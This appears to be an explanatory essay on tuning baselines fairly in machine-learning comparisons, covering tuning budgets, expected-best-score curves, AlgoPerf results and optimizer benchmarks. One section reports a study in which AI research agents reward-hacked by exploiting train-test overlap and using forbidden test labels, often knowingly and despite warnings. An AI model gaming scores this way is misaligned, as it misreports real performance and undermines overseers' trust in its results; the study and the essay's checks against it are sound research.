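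A referee can prevent most seed hacking by drawing the seeds after both sides have submitted. An advocate who may set the initial parameters could still submit the ones from an unusually lucky run. The referee should therefore accept only a procedure for generating them, such as "scale the embeddings by 0.7", and run that procedure itself.

### When an AI advocate takes a shortcut

A tuner can also raise the score illegitimately by exploiting overlap between the training and test data, or by using the test labels directly. The score is then a poor guide to performance on new data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI research agents cheat in these ways when they could also solve the task honestly or report that it has no solution.

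The researchers built three artificial prediction tasks with 50 numerical features each, and gave seven agents a training set, a public test set and a program that scored predictions on it. The agents edited their code, checked the score and repeated until their time ran out. They could open the public test labels, but were told not to use them except through the scoring program. The researchers kept another test set hidden and made sure the shortcut didn't work there.

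In the first task, each row comes from an entity such as a device or a user, and the target is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

A model that uses only the features x can learn the part of the target that depends on them. The offset bₑ differs for each entity and does not depend on the features. But the same entities appear in the training and public test sets, so an agent can estimate bₑ by looking up an entity's earlier targets and averaging them. This does not work on the hidden set, which contains only new entities.

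| Task | Shortcut | Share of runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rows from shared entities | Average the same entity's training targets | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicate rows | Copy the target of the matching training row | 72.5% |
| Random labels | Fit the public labels, since there is nothing to learn | 16.3% |

Each agent did ten runs for every combination of task, data size and prompt, with two prompts in total. The two language models used as judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, and a third model from an unrelated developer classified 59.5% that way. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, but more than half of its runs logged no experiments, and the rate among the rest was 46.8%.

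One prompt warned the agents against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, but it lowered the rate at which they took shortcuts only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, going from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts slightly more often with the warning. Asking agents to judge each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference. Most of the agents seemed to know they were taking shortcuts. In runs that both judges counted as hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method at least 88% of the time.

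"Hacking" is a debatable label for the first task under the plain prompt, which asked only for a high public score. Averaging a viewer's earlier ratings is a good way to predict that viewer's next one, and it is a mistake only if the model will have to handle new viewers. The results with the warning are more worrying, because those agents had been told which kinds of gain didn't count.

None of these agents was an advocate, and they had good reason to care about the public score. An advocate paid for its score on hidden data would gain nothing from a shortcut that fails there. But an advocate with the same habits might still choose a configuration because that configuration's validation score was inflated, and the baseline would then do badly in the final test. The advocate would lose money, the proposer's margin would grow, and the referee would have the weak baseline it was trying to avoid.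 Scoring the advocate's choice once on a second hidden set, with time left to revise it, would catch many of these cases.

### Checks for the referee

The gap between public and hidden scores is the most useful warning sign in the study by Prasad and colleagues. On the two tasks with numerical targets, the median hacked run had an error 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. Most honest runs also did slightly worse on hidden data, so a small gap isn't suspicious. The judges had seen the hidden scores when they labelled the runs, which makes hacked and honest runs look more clearly separated than they would to a referee who had only the gap.

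This check works only if the hidden data lack the shortcut. If the referee splits the rows at random, the same devices will appear in the training, validation and hidden data, so the lookup will work on all three and no gap will appear. The referee has to keep all rows from one device on the same side of the split, and search for near-duplicates before tuning begins. A written ban didn't stop the agents from using the test labels, which is another reason to withhold those labels.

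Some changes affect the scoring instead of the model. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes several from a contest in training language models. One entry marked capital letters with separate tokens, which changes how the model reads text. The score still counted the bytes of the original text, so the entry couldn't gain just by changing the unit of measurement. Another entry compressed its trained model using sample text the model had generated, and the organizers had to review it carefully before deciding whether to allow it.

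A baseline's advocate could submit equally awkward entries, and a referee with many comparisons to run can't spend days studying each entry. The referee can start by undoing the advocate's changes one at a time, rerunning the baseline after each, and then carefully read only the changes that make a large difference to the score.

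## How should the tuning budget be divided between the two sides?

Even if the proposer and the advocate follow the same rules about what they may change, the side that tries more configurations will usually find a better one. An uneven budget can therefore make one of two equally good methods look better.

### Ten trials against a hundred

Suppose that a random configuration is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. One trial scores at most v with probability v, so all n trials do with probability vⁿ. The expected best score is then

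∫₀¹ (1 − vⁿ) dv = n/(n + 1)

Ten trials reach 0.909 on average and a hundred reach 0.990. If the proposer gives the new method 100 trials and the baseline 10, the new method leads by about 0.08 even when the two methods are identical. In the image example, if the accuracies of different configurations were spread evenly over ten points, this lead would be 0.8 points, as large as the whole margin that remained after the advocate tuned the baseline.

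The side with 100 of the 110 trials has a 91% chance of finding the best configuration, because each configuration is equally likely to be the best. This chance does not depend on how the scores are distributed, although the size of the lead does.

The advantage also shrinks as both budgets grow. Ten more trials add 0.043 to the expected best score after the first 10, but less than 0.001 after the first 100. A referee should worry more about a baseline that got 5 trials when the other side got 50 than about one that got 200 when the other side got 250.

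### Plotting the best score against the budget

A paper that reports only its best score doesn't show how many trials it took. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed instead reporting a curve of the expected best validation score after one trial, two trials and so on, up to the number run. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already derived the same expectation.

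The curve needs no extra training runs. Sort the scores of T random configurations from v₁, the lowest, to v_T, the highest. The estimate for a budget of n trials is

Σ vᵢ [(i/T)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/T)ⁿ]

The bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn from the list with replacement. With scores of 70, 75 and 80 and a budget of two trials, there are nine possible ordered draws. The highest score is 80 in five of them, 75 in three and 70 in one, which gives an estimate of 77.2.

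Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average, because a real search would not draw the same trial twice. Averaging only over pairs of different trials gives 78.3 in the example and has no bias. The bias can also change which model ranks higher. They simulated searches from real tuning results for two neural networks that classify documents. With 25 trials each, the original estimate put the simpler network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25, although the other network, which was harder to tune, was better.

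Dodge's team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) that an unbiased estimate can still be unreliable. At the full budget, where n = T, the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, so it depends on a single run that may have been lucky. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers and drew samples of 15 to 30 from those trials. The unbiased estimate led to choosing the worse classifier more often than the original estimate did, and they recommended keeping the original. Their test covered only one pair of models, and with all 100 trials the two estimates were nearly the same. A referee can avoid most of this dispute by running many more trials than the largest budget shown on the curve.

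The curves for two methods often cross. In the 2019 study, Dodge's team tuned a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network was better beyond that. Researchers could therefore have honestly reported that either the baseline or the new method was better, depending on the budget they used.

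### Equal amounts of what?

In the same experiment, the winner probably depends on whether the budget is measured in trials or in time. One trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one trial of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. After 16 trials each, the network was ahead, with an expected accuracy of 39.5%. But 16 trials of the network take 624 seconds, in which logistic regression could try 400 configurations. Logistic regression's best score in only 50 trials was 39.8%, so it would probably win if both sides got 624 seconds.

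Two studies of word representations show a similar reversal. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, while ELMo uses a language model to compute a list that depends on the sentence. Tang and colleagues found ELMo more accurate whenever both had the same number of trials. Dodge's team used the same film reviews but a different classifier, and measured the budget in time. GloVe was preferable for budgets under two hours, because a GloVe trial took 27 minutes and an ELMo trial almost two hours. ELMo was better with more time, and at ten days the best choice was to keep training ELMo itself on the reviews, the most time-consuming of the three options.

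Elapsed time and total compute are also different units. Five trials run at once on five machines finish as quickly as one trial but use five times as much compute. A referee who limits only elapsed time gives an advantage to whichever side has more machines. Limiting total compute avoids this, but it penalizes a method whose code is slow for reasons unrelated to the method.

Expert hours are the hardest unit to equalize. Rendle and colleagues needed only eight trials to overturn the published results for matrix factorization, because they already knew from the Netflix contest where to look. A log of those trials would not include the years of experience that guided them. AI agents make this a little easier, since the referee can give both sides the same model and the same limit on reasoning, although the model may have been trained on much more text about the old method.

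Measuring the budget in compute seems the best default when one method's trials need much more of it than the other's, because users will need that compute too. If the trials need about the same amount, counting them is simpler and harder to manipulate.

### Should the two budgets be equal?

The main argument for equal budgets is that tuning is part of the work of using a method. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) compare two imaginary optimizers, each with a single hyperparameter. One reaches the lowest loss but only within a narrow range of values, while the other does nearly as well at almost any value. Someone who can run only three trials should choose the second, but comparing the two at their best would favor the first. *DeepOBS* (2019), a suite of test problems for optimizers, also calls for giving every method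 the same computational budget, especially when the methods have different numbers of hyperparameters.

Teja S and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings. By this definition, two people who search different ranges for Adam's learning rate are using different optimizers. On nine tasks, they found that tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other settings at their defaults was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets. They measured the budget in trials, and report that measuring it in time instead did not change their conclusions.

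However, Adam's tuning budget didn't include the earlier experience that produced those defaults. This is the strongest objection to equal budgets. Years of use have shown which of an old method's settings matter and which values work well, so 30 trials in a well-chosen range may be as useful as hundreds in a wide one. Dodge and colleagues concluded that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair, because nobody can measure how much past experience has narrowed the search.

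The proposer also runs uncounted trials while debugging the new method. Dodge's team estimated how many random trials it would take to match the published scores of four models on SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. An old-fashioned baseline that counts overlapping words needed two trials, and the newly proposed model needed 20. BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text, needed 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor. The original papers did not report how these models were tuned. Good intuition could have made some of those trials unnecessary, but some tuning probably went unreported. In a sample of fifty conference papers from 2018, at most 10% reported the number of trials.

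These two hidden advantages favor opposite sides, but they may not cancel. The proposer usually did its debugging runs on the task and validation data used in the comparison, whereas experience with the old method comes mostly from other tasks. That experience can even mislead, as the GPT-3 learning rate did for AdamW. We would therefore count the proposer's earlier runs on the task against its budget. In the image example, where accuracies spread over ten points, an advocate with 30 trials could be at a disadvantage of up to 0.27 points if the proposer made 170 runs before the official 30. The true disadvantage would be smaller, because many of the 170 runs tested ideas that the proposer later dropped.

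A third objection is that methods with more settings need more trials. With four values per setting, trying every combination takes 64 trials for three settings and 1,024 for five. But a tuner can leave the extra settings at fixed values, as Teja S and colleagues did with Adam. If no fixed values work well across tasks, the method is harder to use, and the comparison should show that. Budgets proportional to the number of settings would also reward a proposer for adding settings or counting them generously.

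Giving the baseline a larger budget than the new method can also make sense. Dodge's team point out that if a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner would not change the conclusion. Beating a baseline that had three times as many trials is therefore stronger evidence for the new method than beating it with equal budgets. If the new method loses narrowly, the baseline's lead may come from its extra trials, so the referee would need to repeat the comparison with equal budgets.

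### AlgoPerf's rules

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, is the most developed attempt to write a tuning budget into a contest's rules. Zachary Nado, who led the retuning of the LARS and LAMB baselines, helped design it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) set out the original rules. Each entry trains a fixed set of models, such as an image classifier and a translator, and scores better the faster it reaches a target quality on standard hardware. Entrants may change the training algorithm but not the model.

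The contest has two tracks with different budgets. Under external tuning, each entrant submits one search space for all the tasks, or a list of 20 configurations. The organizers try 20 configurations per task and count only the time taken by the fastest. They repeat the whole search five times with new random seeds and take the median, so that the score reflects what a typical user could expect. Under self-tuning, the entrant gets a single run in each repetition, and any time spent tuning counts toward the score. The time limit is three times as long to make up for this.

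Tuning can add a lot to an entry's run time when it counts toward the measured time. One entry in the first competition ran three configurations of NAdamW, a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, one after another. On an ad-click prediction task, it took 2.96 times the external time limit, while a single well-chosen configuration took 0.75 times the limit.

Neither track limits the work that entrants do beforehand. They may find good defaults with a search that takes a lot of compute, as long as they use the same defaults for every task and don't look up separate settings for each. The organizers also drew slightly altered tasks after entries had closed, and a failure on an altered task cancelled the score on the original. The rules thus don't count prior experience, but they make it harder to benefit from experience that applies to only one task. A referee could do the same by choosing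 the final dataset after both sides have declared their search spaces.

### What the first competition found

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. To save computing time, the organizers had cut the external budget from 20 trials to five before entries closed. Even with five trials, scoring one externally tuned entry took 350 training runs and an average of 3,469 hours on a machine with eight V100 processors. At that rate, 20 trials would have taken nearly 14,000 hours per entry.

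The organizers also supplied the baseline, NAdamW with a standard warmup and decay of the learning rate. They tuned it separately for each track, so that settings chosen for five trials would not make it look weak when it had only one. The winner under external tuning, a version of Shampoo that runs across several processors, trained about 28% faster than the baseline. The winner of the self-tuning track, Schedule-Free AdamW, averages the parameters over time instead of following a preset decay, and trained about 8% faster than the baseline.

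The 28% probably overstates Shampoo's lead over the Adam family. Generalized Adam, which placed third, had a search space that covered AdamW, NAdamW and plain gradient descent with or without momentum. It was 11% faster than the baseline, so Shampoo's lead over it was about 19%. Some of the people who ran the benchmark, including Dahl and Nado, submitted this entry. They had a reason to make a familiar family of methods win, and with the same five trials they reduced Shampoo's lead by about a third.

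The self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both could complete, even though it used one configuration and the baseline had the best of five. Its advantage therefore can't have come from a larger budget at test time, but it might have come from more careful preparation.

Repeating the searches also affected the scores. On one image classifier, the baseline and Shampoo each reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions, but in fewer than the three needed for a valid score. With only one repetition, either could have been scored as a success or a failure.

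AlgoPerf resembles the proposed arrangement in how it sets budgets and in having the organizers run the final test. Unlike in the proposed arrangement, no one was assigned to tune the baseline or rewarded according to how much it improved, though anyone could enter a better-tuned version of an old method, as the Generalized Adam team did.

### How a larger budget changes the ranking

A later round covered only self-tuning, with nine tasks, newer hardware and a time limit 1.5 times the external-tuning limit, down from three times. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first among 13 entries, with a score of 0.568. An entry based on AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, came second with 0.519. It was set to phase in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but training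 on every task ended long before that, so the slow average hardly took effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW.

Someone trying to promote a new method accidentally produced a standard baseline that beat the organizers' old NAdamW baseline, which scored 0.451 and came fourth. It also beat the entry that used AdEMAMix as intended, which scored 0.246 and came twelfth. An advocate paid according to the baseline's score would have had a reason to look for that configuration.

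The same researchers then ran 100 configurations of four optimizers on all nine tasks. One of the four, DiLoCo, runs AdamW for a number of steps and then takes one larger step in the overall direction it has moved. They scored each configuration by dividing the time limit by the time it needed to reach the target, using an extrapolated time for runs that fell slightly short. Higher scores are better:

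| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all nine tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share of configurations that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

NAdamW is slightly ahead of Muon if one configuration has to serve every task, but Muon is well ahead if the user can tune for each task. The ranking also depends on the number of trials. DiLoCo had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five trials, after which NAdamW and Muon overtook it. A referee who allowed five trials could therefore declare DiLoCo the best of the four, even though its best achievable score is the lowest.

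DiLoCo's low failure rate may be due more to the search than to the optimizer. Its highest permitted learning rate was only about three times its lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW and 10,000 times for AdEMAMix. A narrow range around good values is a form of prior tuning, and here it may have helped more than dozens of trials. It would also be hard to base budgets on the number of settings, since the study lists three for NAdamW in one place and seven in another.

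Equal time would not have removed every source of unfairness. Muon does extra matrix arithmetic at each step, and in one version every processor repeats all of it. Dividing that work among the processors raised Muon's score from 0.383 to 0.423 without changing the algorithm. Better settings made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.314 to 0.423, but an advocate with a budget measured in hours might still benefit from spending the first few on making the code faster.

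### Is another trial worth its cost?

An advocate who pays for its own computing will stop when the next trial costs more than it is likely to earn. Take the image example again, with accuracies spread evenly over ten points, and suppose that the advocate earns 1 unit per point and each trial costs 0.01 units. After n trials, one more is expected to add

10/((n + 1)(n + 2))

points. An advocate who has to fix the number of trials in advance would choose 31, and would end up about 0.31 points short of the best possible score on average. Paying four times as much per point raises the number of trials only to 62 and halves the shortfall. The referee can avoid this expense by giving the advocate a fixed amount of free computing time, so that stopping early saves the advocate nothing.

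The referee could also use the same computing time to run more seeds instead of tuning the baseline further. In the image example, thirty more runs could raise the baseline's trials from 30 to 60, reducing its expected shortfall from 0.32 to 0.16 points. They could instead raise the number of seeds per side from five to twenty, reducing the margin's standard error by the same amount. If the proposer has already tuned the new method close to its limit, the two options are about equally useful.

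If both methods have had only 30 trials and respond to tuning in the same way, they fall short of their best scores by about the same amount, so the margin between them is roughly right. Extra trials for the baseline alone would then make the margin less accurate, and it would be better to use those runs for more seeds. Neither extra tuning nor more seeds would help much if the result is already clear, as with a margin of 4 points, which would remain after both.

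A third option is to repeat the comparison on another task. AlgoPerf's organizers tended to favor this when they cut the number of trials, and later proposed replacing the altered tasks with one or two new ones. Their results support the choice. Dropping any one of the eight main tasks left the rankings largely stable, but scoring the entries on only three tasks changed them substantially. For a referee who has tested a method on a single dataset, a second dataset is probably more useful than another 30 trials on the first.

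### When to stop

A common rule is to stop after several trials in a row without improvement, but with random search this is far too early. The best of the first 20 trials is as likely to fall in the first ten as in the second ten, so at least half of all tuners who stop after ten trials without improvement will have stopped by trial 20. At that point, 20 more trials would still have an even chance of finding something better.

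The size of the gain is more informative. In the ten-point example, going from 15 trials to 30 adds 0.30 points on average, and all the trials after that would add only 0.32 more. The referee could estimate the curve from the trials so far and stop once the last doubling of the budget has gained less than the smallest difference that matters. This works less well if rare configurations are much better than the rest, because the curve may look flat until somebody finds one. Dodge and colleagues make no claims about the curve beyond the trials run.

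The estimate also needs an error range. A standard method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores. Tang's team found that, at a budget of 20 trials, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) offers bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability, whatever the distribution of scores, and presents them as a way to judge whether a method is well tuned or really better than a baseline. A referee who checked the bands after every batch of trials and stopped at the first favourable result would lose that guarantee, so the times for checking should be set beforehand.

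These calculations assume that the trials are independent random draws. A skilled advocate will use each result to choose the next configuration, and may change the search space partway through, as the team that retuned Nesterov momentum did between rounds. Progress can then stall and resume, so a sensible compromise is to require a minimum number of trials and at least one change of search space before the advocate may stop early.

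### A margin for every pair of budgets

Because no division suits every reader, the referee can report the margin for several budgets on each side. If n is the number of trials for the new method and m the number for the baseline, the table contains

expected best N after n trials − expected best B after m trials

Imagine a baseline that is easy to tune, with accuracies spread evenly between 76% and 82%, and a new method with a slightly higher ceiling and much worse failures, with accuracies between 63% and 83%. The expected margins, in points, are:

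| Trials for the new method | Baseline with 5 trials | Baseline with 30 trials | Baseline with 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If the proposer chose the budgets, they could report a margin of 1.9 points for the new method, while an advocate hostile to it could choose budgets that give −2.3. With equal budgets, the baseline leads up to 12 trials and the new method leads from 14. Somebody who can run only five trials is better off with the baseline, even though the new method is one point better when both are at their best.

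Each side needs to run its 200 trials only once, because the referee can calculate every cell from the stored scores. These are validation scores, so the referee should retrain the chosen configurations and score them on the test data for at least a few cells, including the one in the headline. If the advocate searched by hand instead of at random, the formula for the expected best doesn't apply, but the referee can still test the best configuration found after 5, 30 and 200 trials.

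## Does the advocate find the baseline's best configuration?

A failed search for a baseline configuration that beats the new method is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If the advocate finds a single configuration that wins on fresh seeds and unseen data, the claimed margin is gone, however the advocate found it. If the advocate uses up its budget without finding one, either none exists or the search missed it. In the image example, where the tuned baseline scores 81.2 and the new method 82.0, the referee learns that B\* is at least about 81.2, but not whether it is above 82.0.

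A successful search shows only that the baseline can beat the new method as the proposer tuned it. The new method might take the lead again with better settings.

### How many failures are enough?

Call a configuration good if it would beat the new method, and let p be the share of the search space that is good. The probability that n random trials all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of configurations are good, 30 random trials miss all of them 21% of the time. It takes 59 trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

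By the same formula, if more than about 3/n of the configurations were good, n random trials would find one at least 95% of the time. Thirty failed trials are therefore good evidence that fewer than 10% of configurations are good, and 300 that fewer than 1% are, though no number of failed trials shows that p is zero.

The share of good configurations, p, can be tiny even for a familiar method, because several settings may have to be right at once. If two settings each have good values in a fifth of their range, p is 0.04, and 74 random trials give a 95% chance of finding a good configuration. With five such settings, p is 0.00032, and the same chance takes about 9,400 trials. A tuner who varies one setting at a time, with 20 trials for each, would have about a 94% chance of finding good values for all five, but only if a good value for one setting raises the score while the others are still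 bad.

If the search space leaves out the good region, p is zero and the search fails however long it runs. An advocate could log 10,000 trials and look thorough with no chance of finding a good configuration. Widening the ranges reduces this risk but makes good configurations rarer within the space. Doubling the range of one setting can halve p, and doubling the ranges of five can divide it by 32.

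### How a wider search overturned a result about Adam

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, give an example in which the choice of search space decided the result. In an influential 2017 paper, Wilson and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes. They concluded that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's update based on the size of its recent gradients, did worse than non-adaptive ones such as plain gradient descent and Heavy Ball, an early form of momentum. Cooper's team repeated the experiment with the original grid of learning rates and got the same result.

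They then tuned one more of Adam's settings, epsilon. Adam changes each parameter by

η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients and v is an average of their squares. Epsilon (ε) is usually 10⁻⁸ and is there to prevent division by zero, so most people leave it alone. But if ε is enormous, √v hardly matters and the update is close to (η/ε)m, which is how Heavy Ball works. With the right settings, then, Adam should do about as well as Heavy Ball.

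The team first ran Adam once at each power of ten for ε from 10⁻¹² to 10¹², then repeatedly narrowed the range towards the best results, ending between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². With large values of ε, Adam matched the other optimizers and the published conclusion no longer held, even though the original differences were statistically significant.

A tuner who widened only the range of ε would have missed this, because with ε at 10¹¹ and an ordinary learning rate of 0.001, the effective learning rate is 10⁻¹⁴ and the model barely learns. Cooper and colleagues therefore searched over the ratio η/ε, between 0.5 and 0.7, the range that suited Heavy Ball. They knew where to look because they had read the formula, and they were sure of the outcome before running any trials. An advocate with the same knowledge would need far fewer trials than one who searched at random.

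The result is weak evidence about whether adaptive updates are useful, because Adam with such a large ε is hardly adaptive. Cooper and colleagues accept that a narrower claim about Adam with small ε might have held.

A search can also miss good values inside its range. In a second example, the team trained a small language model with Nesterov momentum and with Heavy Ball. Nesterov momentum won when they tried nine learning rates between 1 and 40, but Heavy Ball won when they tried only four of those nine (10, 20, 30 and 40).

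### A demon who chooses the search space

To work out when a comparison can be trusted, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead the reader. The demon may run a search with any permitted ranges and any seed, delete results it dislikes, and stop whenever it wants, but it can't predict which random numbers a seed will produce. A conclusion is "possible within t" if the demon has a strategy that is certain to produce supporting results and takes at most t hours of computing on average. The demon can be certain because it can keep trying. If a ten-hour search gives the misleading result once in a hundred attempts, the demon needs 1,000 hours on average.

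A method of comparison is safe against a demon with time budget t if the demon can't use it to support both a conclusion and its opposite within that time. This matters even when everyone is honest, because a tuner who picks search ranges out of habit can happen to pick the same ones as the demon. A proposer who tunes both methods has much of the demon's freedom. If an advocate tunes the baseline instead, the proposer no longer chooses the baseline's search space or which of its results to show.

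The team's defence is to run several random searches and draw a conclusion only if they all agree. An honest researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K and compares the methods separately in each group. If the demon can mislead one group with probability q, it needs about KR/q^R trials to mislead all of them. The team proved that the defence works if

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

with t counted in trials. The number γ measures how much the permitted search distributions can differ. No set of configurations may be more than e^γ times as likely under one distribution as under another.

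The number of trials the honest researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's budget, but it can still be very large. Suppose the demon can run a million trials and each group contains ten trials. If everyone must use the same distribution, γ is zero and the researcher needs 317 groups, or about 3,200 trials. If one permitted distribution can make some configurations 2.7 times as likely as another does, γ is 1 and the researcher needs about 470,000 trials.

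The theorem also doesn't cover the reversal in the VGG16 example. A search that fixes ε at 10⁻⁸ includes no large values, so no finite γ can relate it to a search that does. To deal with this, Cooper and colleagues first found a good range for ε and then applied a simplified defence inside it. In a baseline comparison, the advocate would have to find that range before the guarantee applies, and this would be the advocate's hardest job.

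In the simplified version, they ran 200 random trials for each optimizer. They drew 11 of these at random, took a majority vote on which optimizer was better, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 78.8% of the draws, the majority result was that plain gradient descent did not beat Adam, and in 83.2% it was that Heavy Ball did not beat Adam. Both conclusions hold if 75% agreement is required, only the one about Heavy Ball holds at 80%, and neither holds at 90%.

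These votes seem to reflect typical trials rather than the best ones. Many of the Heavy Ball runs ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, although the best reached about 92%. Such failures matter to somebody who can run only a few trials, but they give a referee little information about B\*.

Cooper and colleagues also say that their defence doesn't guarantee anything about how good the methods really are. If every permitted search space omits the baseline's best configurations, all the searches can lead to the same wrong conclusion. They advise extending each range until performance starts to get worse. A referee can easily check this in the advocate's log, because the search isn't finished if the best learning rate is the highest one tried.

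### Two careful benchmarks that disagree about Muon

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared 11 optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues did the retuning described at the start. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. Each team included someone who had helped invent an optimizer it tested, Sophia for Wen's team and AdEMAMix for Semenov's. Both teams wanted a fair comparison, but they ranked Muon differently. Wen's team found that Muon clearly beat MARS, which adds a step to AdamW to reduce gradient noise. Semenov's team found that MARS beat Muon on their largest models, which had 720 million parameters, and that AdEMAMix did slightly better than both.

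| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Muon against MARS | Muon ahead | MARS ahead at 720 million parameters |
| AdEMAMix | Not tested | Best overall |
| Tokens per batch for the smallest models | At least 400,000 | Mostly 16,000 or 131,000 |
| Learning rates for larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Length of each training text | 4,096 tokens | 512 tokens |

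Wen's team did not test AdEMAMix, so their results can't contradict its first place in the other study. The two studies do conflict over Muon and MARS.

Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix both reduce noise, so these two optimizers should gain most when batches are small. The teams chose different batch sizes partly because of their hardware. Wen's team had 128 processors that work efficiently only on large batches, while Semenov's experiments appear to have used between one and eight larger processors.

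This explanation fits MARS poorly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. It ranked second at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, well above the minimum in Wen's experiments. Batch size may still affect how well Muon does, but it can't by itself explain why MARS came out ahead.

The learning rate is a more promising explanation. Wen's team ran full sweeps on models with 520 million parameters and generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. According to Wen's team, Semenov's team reused rates from smaller models on larger ones and did not retune them for some optimizers. In the sweep Semenov's team ran on its smallest models, the highest rate tried, 0.002, was the best one for SOAP and for D-Muon, a variant of Muon, so both might have done better at even higher rates. MARS did about equally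 well across the whole range, so stopping the sweep too early would have hurt it less.

The teams also ran different versions of Muon. The basic version has no weight decay on the weight matrices, while D-Muon applies it to every parameter. Semenov and colleagues found D-Muon much better at all three model sizes they tried. But based on their list of tuned settings, they appear to have given only the basic version a separate learning rate for the matrices. Wen's team tuned Muon's learning rates for the matrices and the embeddings separately, and reported that this helped.

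No one has shown how much of the disagreement each difference accounts for. Someone could test this by taking one of Semenov's settings and changing the learning-rate range, the batch size and the version of Muon one at a time. Thousands of careful runs did not settle the ranking, because they covered many methods and conditions and each team had fixed some choices in advance. An advocate for Muon would have had a reason to question those choices, and especially to try a learning rate above 0.002.

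### How well do AI agents tune?

No published experiment appears to have rewarded or trained an agent to tune a baseline and then checked how close it came to a known best configuration. But several studies have measured how well agents tune for other purposes.

The most direct evidence comes from Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They compared nine methods for tuning the same 14 settings of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each method had 24 hours on one processor, with five minutes per trial, and the team ran each method three times. The score is bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on text, so lower is better. Every method started from a configuration that scored about 0.991.

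| Tuner | What it may change | Best score, averaged over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

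TPE and CMA-ES are conventional tuning programs. TPE tracks which values are common in good trials and rare in bad ones, and proposes more of them. CMA-ES samples configurations from a probability distribution centered on its current best estimate, then shifts and reshapes the distribution after each batch of results.

The Qwen agent that could change only the settings did worse than random search because it settled early on a small range of settings. Between trials, its settings changed about a twenty-fifth as much as they did in random search. This is worrying because an advocate who may tune the settings but not the code has the same job. But Qwen3.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might explore more widely.

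When Claude Opus 4.6 could edit the code, it did about as well as TPE, which had less freedom and cost almost nothing to run beyond the training itself. Their results differed by 0.0002, much less than the variation between runs of either. A referee who hires an AI advocate should therefore also run a conventional tuner and keep whichever configuration does better.

The hybrid, which Ferreira's team calls Centaur, performed best. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but on 30% of trials a language model is given CMA-ES's current estimates and recent results and may replace the proposal. The team attributes the gain to the model's knowledge of how such networks train. That may be true of Opus, but a version using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters still reached 0.9766, even though that model barely improved the starting score on its own. Some of the gain may come from interrupting CMA-ES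 when it gets stuck.

Luck also matters a great deal. The best of the three CMA-ES runs reached 0.9741 and the worst only 0.9829, a gap about half the size of the best tuner's improvement over the starting configuration. A referee who ran CMA-ES once could get a strong baseline or a mediocre one, and could not tell which from the final score.

### What agents miss in longer searches

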